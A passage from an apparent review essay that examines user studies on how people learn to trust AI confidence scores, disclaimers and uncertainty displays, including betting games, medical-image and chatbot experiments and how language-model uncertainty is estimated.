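| Reversed | 42% | 69% | Believe below 50% | Varied widely |

In a session of roughly nine minutes, people learned to use the two shifted scores about as well as the standard one, though they still fell short of the 97% that a perfect learner could have reached. With the overconfident score, they corrected only partly and kept believing some scores they should have doubted.

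The model describes this learning with two numbers. Write c for the score on the screen and v for the chance that the person gives the AI of being right. Then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

The logarithm turns a probability into log-odds, which are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers every judgement, and sensitivity, w, sets how strongly the person reacts to differences in the score. Someone who believes the score exactly as shown has b = 0 and w = 1.

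After each round, both numbers move by the same kind of rule as the reliability estimates in Strickland and colleagues' experiments, with the result again 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

- new b = old b + α × (result − v)
- new w = old w + β × (result − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

Here α and β are learning rates, and each takes one value when the AI was right and another when it was wrong.

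At the start, people had an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. They therefore treated a score of 90% as about 89%, but inflated lower scores, treating 50% as 65% and 20% as 41%. This may be why they had to adjust so little to the underconfident score. By these figures, they initially believed the AI when its score was above about 30%, which is close to the best cutoff for the underconfident score, and mainly had to learn to apply that cutoff more consistently.

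A weak reaction to scores could also explain a surprising result by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which Fregosi and colleagues discuss. In some conditions, people made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. If people discount a score, exaggerating it may bring them closer to the truth. But in the learning experiment, sensitivity rose from around 0.6 to nearly 3 over 50 rounds for the three scores that weren't reversed, so an exaggeration that helps people at first might mislead them later.

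With the overconfident score, baseline trust moved more after errors (α = 0.46) than after correct answers (α = 0.29). Suppose someone with b = 0.62 and w = 0.6 sees a score of 70% and then learns that the AI was wrong. Their estimate of the AI's chance of being right at that score would fall from 76% to 68%, and a few such errors would make them noticeably more sceptical.

The reversed score was much harder to learn. By the end, 44% of people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers describe them as resistant to changing their first assumption. But their average sensitivity to the score ended up near zero, so as a group they had stopped treating a high score as a sign that the recommendation was right, even if they never learned that it meant the recommendation was probably wrong. Ignoring such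 a score would be reasonable for a user with other evidence to rely on.

All four scores were unusually easy to learn from, because right and wrong answers had almost completely different scores. Even the standard score was not well calibrated. When it showed 60%, the AI was right about 96% of the time. Researchers often measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones by how often a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the standard score, that would happen more than 99% of the time. For the best signal that Poelitz and colleagues could get from their AI across all its recorded moves, it happened 65% of the time. With a score like that, people can learn much less from each result about what the score means, so learning should take far longer.

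Immediate feedback also greatly affected what people could learn. A doctor might wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and may never hear about patients who went elsewhere. Li and Steyvers acknowledge this limit, and that their participants could not judge the dots themselves. People who can check a case have another source of information about the AI, but their own opinions can also make it harder to judge the AI accurately.

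### After a few confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, report a less hopeful result with the same kind of feedback. In each of 60 rounds, people saw an AI's answer to an invented question and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then found out if they were correct. Some people saw reasonable confidence scores throughout. Others saw reasonable scores for ten rounds, then had five rounds in which the AI was wrong with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more with reasonable scores.

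People who saw the five confident errors bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Their judgements were right 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the control group. After the errors, they earned an average of 4.0 cents a round, while the control group earned 5.2. Their bets remained low to the end of the game.

Another group had five rounds in which the AI was right but gave a confidence of 40% or less. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that this damaged trust less than confident errors did, which is consistent with the idea that people forgive underconfidence more easily than overconfidence. But this group earned 4.2 cents a round, nearly as little as after the confident errors. In the city-photo experiment, the underconfident AI also reduced people's accuracy about as much as the overconfident one. Designers therefore can't assume that lowering every score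 is safe.

These results look inconsistent with those of Li and Steyvers, whose participants adapted to an overconfident score within 50 rounds. One difference is that Li and Steyvers kept the bias constant, so participants could correct for it the same way in every round. In the betting game, the score was accurate, then badly wrong, then accurate again. No single adjustment would have worked throughout, and participants who had seen the score fail without warning had some reason to expect it to fail again.

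The studies also measured different things. Li and Steyvers asked people only whether the AI was right or wrong, and by that measure the people in the betting game also recovered. In the last 20 rounds, those who had seen five confident errors judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% in the control group. But they bet less than the control group, 5.3 cents rather than 6.8.

That reluctance explains most of the lost earnings. Someone who is right with probability p gains an average of (2p − 1) times the bet. At 90%, a bet of 5.3 cents earns about 4.2 cents, and a bet of 6.8 cents would have earned 5.4. Anyone who was right 90% of the time and cared only about average earnings should have bet the full 10 cents in every round, so even the control group was cautious. Recording only yes-or-no choices would have hidden this loss. In real work, the same reluctance might lead users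 to spend time double-checking advice they already believe.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. One error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be due to chance, while three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents. People may therefore forgive one confident error but not several. Seven or nine errors did not lower bets any further, although earnings kept falling.

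The loss of trust also spread to other kinds of question. When only the mathematics questions or only the trivia questions had confident errors, bets fell by 0.9 cents on the affected kind and by 0.5 cents on the other. In Lee and See's terms, trust had some functional specificity, but not much. Betting less on the unaffected kind could be a mistake or a sensible precaution, depending on whether a real system's faults tend to stay within one subject, which the participants had no way to know.

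### Telling people about limitations in advance

Explaining a system's weaknesses before anyone uses it might reduce the damage done by unexpected confident mistakes. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK who had no special training. Each person looked at 15 images of skin lesions with an AI's melanoma score, a map of the image areas that had influenced that score, and a separate reliability score. The reliability score was low when an image was unlike those the AI had learned from.

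The reliability score is useful because a classifier can make a high-confidence prediction on an unfamiliar image. In one of the study's examples, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 while the reliability score was only 11. A user who looked only at the melanoma score would see a confident warning of cancer. The reliability score is meant to make users cautious about such a warning.

Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, another saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident examples, and a fourth saw one of each. The last group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's prediction considerably, even though the lesion was the same.

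People who saw the disclosure of limitations trusted the individual predictions more on average (73%) than people who saw no examples (67%), though the disclosure might be expected to make them more doubtful. Ventura and colleagues conclude that only the disclosure reliably affected the calibration of these ratings. But these two groups also differed in whether they saw examples. People who saw the same mix of examples without the disclosure averaged 71%, and the two-point difference between them and the disclosure group could easily be due to chance. The examples may account for most of the increase, perhaps because they made the system feel familiar.

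Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because participants did not learn which lesions were melanomas. Without the diagnosis, a person with no medical training has little reason to trust a wrong prediction less than a correct one.

Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases a person saw mattered far more than the introduction, and suggest that people noticed the quality of the predictions. This is hard to judge because they measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance on that person's cases. If everyone reported 70% trust regardless of what they saw, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would appear perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right 50% of the time would be off by 20 points, even though nobody had reacted to anything. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation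 in this distance but only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, about as much as the introduction added.

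## Confidence indicators on chatbot answers

Most chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. The notice may make people rely on the chatbot less, but it can't show them which answers to doubt, because it is the same for correct and invented answers. A confidence indicator changes from answer to answer, so it could in principle reduce reliance and also show people which answers to doubt.

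A permanent notice might still help people decide when to rely on a chatbot's answer if it reminds them to check. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people difficult questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and photos of jars of jelly beans to count by eye. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. A disclaimer urging people to verify the advice improved their choices about when to follow it on the LSAT questions, but not on the jars. This is consistent with the disclaimer working as a reminder, since people can work through a logic question again but can't verify a count of half-hidden jelly beans. Highlighting the words the model was unsure of affected reliance less than the disclaimer did. In general, the aids in the study made people follow less bad advice but also less good advice.

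People may stop noticing a disclaimer they have seen hundreds of times, but the evidence on this is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice with a disclaimer in various positions and found that position had no significant effect. The measure was also poor, since people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more because of it.

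### Where a language model's score comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) score a word by taking the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% gets about 71%, or 29% uncertainty. These scores take almost no extra computation, but they reflect uncertainty about the wording as well as the facts. The word "about" will look uncertain if "roughly" was almost as probable, and a popular misconception may have high probability throughout.

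Another method is to ask the model for a confidence score. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) does this by feeding the question and answer back to the model with the instruction "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." This is easy to do with any chatbot, but the scores tend to be too high.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, generate five answers, which form ten pairs, and count the pairs in which the answers don't contradict each other. If four answers give one date and the fifth gives another, six of the ten pairs agree and the score is 60%. Made-up details often change from one attempt to the next, so this method can catch them, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. It also takes longer. With web searches added, the whole process took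 17 to 26 seconds per answer.

### One score for a long answer

A single confidence score suits a question such as who wrote *1984*. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) contrasts this with asking who George Orwell was, where the answer may contain many claims, some right and some wrong. According to earlier work quoted in *PIE* (2025), a score of x% for such an answer could mean either that the model is x% sure the whole answer is correct or that it is sure x% of the answer is correct.

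The chance that a whole answer is right can be much lower than the chance that any one claim in it is right. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. On average, 19 of them will be right, but the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. A chatbot could display 95% as its confidence in each claim or 36% as its confidence in the whole biography, and be well calibrated either way.

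Scoring each claim separately removes the ambiguity and shows which claims are uncertain. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared methods based on repeated answers and found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. But the reader of the biography must then read 20 scores instead of one.

### What people take "85% confident" to mean

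In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied what ordinary users make of such scores through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151. All participants lived in the United States and already used AI. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot and therefore a commercial interest in which indicators are worth building.

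The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine, with labels such as "85%" under its answers. They all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. The table lists the interpretations Warren and colleagues report. The other two columns contain inferences from each one.

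| What people took the score to be | What 85% would mean for an answer with 20 claims | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is correct | An 85% chance that it contains no mistakes | Check it if a mistake would be costly |
| The share of the answer that is correct | About three wrong claims | Check every claim that matters |
| The share that comes from the cited source | About three claims that aren't in the source | Judge the source, and check whatever goes beyond it |
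| Agreement among sources | Most sources support the answer | Read the ones that don't |
| A sign that the chatbot has already checked | The checking is finished | None |

The last reading is the most worrying because it leads users to skip checking an answer when the confidence estimate itself involved no checking. One interviewee took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another used the score as intended, to decide how much of their own research to do.

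Eight interviews can show that these readings exist, but not how common they are. The survey could have measured that, but it included no question about what a percentage meant. For health advice, 79% of respondents thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-play and games. Almost 95% said they checked a chatbot's answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at its sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods, perhaps because few people had thought of it.

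### A small effect on 5,151 people

In the experiment, each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer, had to look at it for at least 30 seconds, and then rated it. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2-kilogram block accelerates when pushed, or what dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, doctors recommend. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100.

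Some people saw the answer alone. Others saw one of five indicators:

- a small label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the chatbot's sources
- source icons, plus a sentence in the answer that expressed confidence or doubt, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

People then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust and overall impression again. The table gives differences measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

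| Difference in ratings | Before people knew | After they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, correct versus wrong answers | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Overall impression, correct versus wrong answers | 0.12 | 2.40 |
| Trust, largest significant gap between two indicators | 0.16 | No significant effect |
| Overall impression, largest significant gap between two indicators | 0.20 | No significant effect |

The type of indicator explained about 0.3% of the variation in initial trust, an effect that only a very large experiment could detect. No indicator produced significantly more or less trust than showing none. Small labels and source icons led to more trust than percentages did, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. One possible reason is that "30%" sounds worse than "low confidence", which would lower the average trust among people who saw percentages.

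The average for each type of indicator mixes high and low readings, so comparing types shows little about whether people responded to the reading itself. Warren and colleagues tested this separately and found that, on a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. A randomly chosen person who saw high confidence would give a higher rating than one who saw low confidence about 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

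The experiment couldn't show whether indicators help people separate right answers from wrong ones, because Warren and colleagues made high confidence readings equally likely for both. Correct answers scored about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, high confidence added another 0.15, and the two effects didn't significantly depend on each other. A perfect indicator, always high on right answers and low on wrong ones, might therefore have widened the gap to about 0.3 points, which is still very small on a five-point scale.

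Unsurprisingly, the effects disappeared once people knew the correct answer, since they no longer needed a confidence score to judge whether the chatbot was right. The score could still have helped them judge the chatbot itself, because one that gives a wrong answer at 30% confidence deserves more trust than one that gives it at 85%. The test of indicator types would have missed this, again because it averaged over high and low readings.

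In the separate analysis of confidence levels, trust fell by 0.57 points after people learned the truth if the indicator had shown high confidence, and by 0.41 if it had shown low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident mistakes are particularly damaging and suggest that indicators should err towards showing low confidence. However, high-confidence answers tended to have higher ratings to begin with, so they had further to fall. Confidence scores that were much too low also did harm in the betting game run by Dhuliawala and colleagues, which is another reason to doubt the advice.

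Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence indicators worked less well for medical questions, where people say they need them most, but the indicators' effect was not significantly smaller for those questions. People did rate the medical answers as less accurate, though this might be partly because every medical answer told them to consult a professional.

Participants gave all of these ratings after looking once at a screenshot, and they had no decision to make afterwards. People who had used an indicator for weeks might have learned what its readings meant, and people about to take the medicine might have looked more carefully. The experiment is good evidence that an unfamiliar indicator has little effect when people first see it.

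### More detail and less checking

Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions with two possible answers each, and showed them answers from gpt-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. People could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

The four groups had 48 participants each. The first saw no scores. The second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer's words on red backgrounds, which were darker for more uncertain words. The scores for whole answers and arguments came from asking the model, and the scores for words came from token probabilities.

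| Scores shown | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model significantly more often, but it raised their acceptance of right and wrong answers by almost the same amount, so they were no better at choosing when to agree. No display significantly changed accuracy, which was lowest with the display that gave a score for the whole answer.

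The diagram of reasoning steps didn't raise agreement, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The paper also gives much lower click rates for the diagram group, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Twelve people in this group reported not checking, compared with five in the group that saw a score for the whole answer and four in the group that saw marked words. One explained that the AI had summarised all the key information.

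More detail could make people less careful for several reasons. When a few words are marked in red, readers may assume the rest has been checked, when the model has only given it a high probability. A diagram of arguments with scores looks like the result of an examination, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used it instead of checking elsewhere. But the same model wrote the answer, the arguments and the scores, so the diagram was unlikely to reveal a factual error that a web search might have caught. Studying a diagram also takes effort, and people may feel afterward that they have done enough checking.

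These explanations go a little beyond the evidence, because the displays differed in more than detail. The diagram looked nothing like the coloured text, and the scores came from different methods. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method and picture. That is fair for a designer choosing between real products, but it means the experiment can't isolate detail as the cause. They also compared each of the three displays with a group that saw no scores, using about ten measures. Around one or two of those roughly 30 comparisons would be significant by chance. They found about six, so some of the effects are probably real, but the rise in agreement was only just significant.

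The lack of improvement in accuracy is easier to explain. Scores can help only if they tend to be worse for wrong answers, and Villavicencio and colleagues didn't choose or adjust these scores for quality. They also balanced the questions so that right and wrong answers were equally common, as were the different levels of uncertainty. If they balanced uncertainty within the right answers and within the wrong ones, the scores contained no information about which answers to accept, and no display of them could have helped. Many participants also checked answers without seeing any scores. All the participants had experience with AI, nearly all had degrees, and the search panel was right in front of them, so a display had less room to make them more careful.

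The study is also limited because it used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. People may respond to red words in much the same way whatever the model, but whether that response helps them depends on how often the model is right. Half the answers in this study were wrong, so the extra agreement did as much harm as good and looked like over-reliance. If a stronger model were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, marking words would raise their accuracy from about 81% to 86%, because nearly all the extra agreement would be with correct answers.

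If mistakes were rarer, checking would also catch fewer of them, so a drop in checking would do less harm on average. But the remaining mistakes could be harder to spot, and one wrong dose may matter more than many right ones. A newer model might also produce better confidence scores. The study is therefore more useful as a warning about how people react to detail than as an estimate of the effect of confidence scores in a current chatbot.

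### Telling people what to check

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, built a tool that gives people instructions along with the scores. It marks doubtful words, sentences and passages in a long answer, as well as statements that seem to conflict. It ranks them by how much they need checking, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests what to do about it, such as searching the web or asking the model a particular question.

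Eighteen people used this tool on one answer and a simpler display on another. The simpler display used the same scoring system to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote the answers, which were biographies or explanations of events and scientific ideas. Participants had to imagine handing the text to a teammate and could make up to five checks on it.

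| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Checks spent on statements that were correct, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the statements checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in correct judgements, which was half a check per person. People with U-Lens wasted far fewer checks but were not clearly better at deciding whether a statement was true.

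Almost every statement people checked with U-Lens contained a real error, so someone who called every statement wrong without checking would have been right about 97% of the time. People were right 72.5% of the time, failing to recognise about a quarter of the errors the tool had led them to. They evidently didn't treat the tool's suspicion as proof. In interviews, most said they judged by the evidence they found, and they followed the tool's main suggestion for how to check in only 43 of 90 cases. This independence is reassuring, though here it led to some wrong answers.

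People who saw the sentence labels had to work out for themselves which low-support sentences to choose and what might be wrong in each. One participant complained that a label doesn't show exactly what is in question. The reliability gauge in Okamura and Yamada's first drone experiment had a similar weakness.

People may stop reading whatever the tool leaves unmarked. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another read the unmarked text less carefully and ended up with a fragmented understanding of the subject. The study counted how many checks found errors, but not how many errors remained at the end. People who found five errors with the tool's help could still end up more confident in a text that contains a sixth. The study also used answers chosen for their moderate number of errors, so there was usually something to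 find. In a nearly flawless answer, the tool would have led people to check more correct statements.

### When the indicator is always right

An experiment by Zhang, Huang and colleagues gives the clearest sign that an indicator can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed 81 people three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate and some contained inventions, such as a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty". One text appeared on its own, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a panel that named sources and showed how many of the text's claims had support. People rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

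| Display | Accurate texts | Invented texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

Without a display, people couldn't tell the accurate texts from the invented ones. The panel produced a large gap between the two, but the researchers had set it to show full support for every accurate text and none for any invented one, instead of using readings from the scoring system.

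Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested their real scoring system on 200 chatbot answers, 41 of which were wrong. It was barely better than chance, scoring right answers above wrong ones 53.5% of the time. Counting web sources was no better than chance, partly because popular misconceptions also have many sources. Measuring agreement among repeated answers worked better, at 60%.

Suppose people follow the panel completely, rating a text 8.08 when the panel shows full support and 3.93 when it shows none. If the panel were right 53.5% of the time for both supported and unsupported texts, the gap between their ratings would, by a rough calculation, shrink from 4.15 points to about 0.3. The experiment therefore measures what a perfect indicator could do, as does the study by Poelitz and colleagues, with its hand-placed expressions of doubt.

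The effect of the banner is harder to interpret. The banner never varied, so readers couldn't have used it to tell which texts were accurate, yet the gap between accurate and invented texts was larger with it than without it. It may have made people read more critically. But the topics were also unevenly distributed. With the banner, the accurate texts were about silk and matcha, and the invented ones were about quantum computing. The panel has the same problem, because it appeared with invented text only when the topic was matcha. Some of each gap may therefore reflect how believable the individual texts were.

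Even so, the panel affected people much more than Warren's indicators did. The gap of 4.15 points covers about 40% of the rating scale, while the estimated gap with a perfect version of Warren's indicators covers about 8%. People in the panel experiment could compare three texts, whereas Warren's participants saw only one answer. The panel also gave a much stronger assurance, because reporting all five claims as verified means that someone has checked them, while "high confidence" leaves that open. This would make a panel more useful than a confidence score when it is accurate and more dangerous when it is not.

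People may also become more doubtful without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit drafts that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. One interface let them look up the source of each sentence in the model's answers to their questions. The other split those answers into claims and marked the ones that the papers didn't support. The researchers found the second interface less usable, and it lowered their trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they left about as much of the draft unchanged as with the first.

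Martin-Boyle and colleagues interpret this as a gap between trust and behaviour, and suggest that editing took too much effort for people who were short of time. This is plausible because the researchers taking part were unpaid volunteers with about 20 minutes per draft. But the measure counted changed words without distinguishing corrections from style edits. Correcting a wrong crew size might change one word and polishing the style might change fifty, so people could have fixed more errors without noticeably changing the total.

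Doubt about one answer may not carry over to the next. In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people were less easily persuaded by an assistant's false claims than by another assistant's true ones. Yet unless they received feedback on who had been right, they later trusted the first assistant as much as others trusted the second. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Chatbot users are usually in the same position because nobody tells them which answers were wrong.
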